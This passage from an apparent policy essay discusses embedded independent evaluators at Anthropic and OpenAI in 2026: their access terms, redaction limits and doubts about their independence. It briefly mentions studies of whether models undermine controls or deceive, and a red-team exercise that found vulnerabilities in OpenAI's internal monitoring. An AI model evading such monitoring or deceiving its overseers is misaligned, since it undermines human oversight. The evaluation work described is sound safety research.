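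*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

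METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in its reviews. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

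Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR published a list of what it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second expert might therefore have interpreted it differently, but outsiders cannot see the redacted evidence to judge for themselves.

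OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) sets out narrower tasks for four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. The interpretability company Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception.

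Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually full terms:

- The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access.
- Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs.
- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can disclose whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions.
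- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, since those models are a major reason to embed evaluators. Transluce itself calls the access "not comparable" to that of an employee.

Apollo's terms add a second layer of attestation. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumors and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company under examination decide whether to confirm an awkward statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

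Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is normal for security flaws, but it could hold back bad news about a model already in use.

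Critics also doubt the evaluators' independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably fail the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research center with some of them. Its critical reviews are evidence that it doesn't approve whatever it sees. But an evaluator that fears losing access can soften a conclusion without outsiders noticing. Government bank examiners don't have this fear, because a bank can't refuse them access.

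Embedded evaluators are most convincing when they find something specific. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's engineers can confirm each vulnerability by repeating the attack, but no similar test can confirm that catastrophic risk is low. Neither kind of finding shows that a particular output, such as the food bank's briefing, can be trusted.

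A commentary by The State of AI points out that no organization accredits AI assessors, and that the first firms to attest to other companies' security controls had no accreditation either. Buyers would not rely on sellers' own assurances, and the criteria for attestation came later. Large customers of AI companies could also demand outside assessment, for example by refusing to sign a contract until an assessor they chose had inspected the company from the inside.
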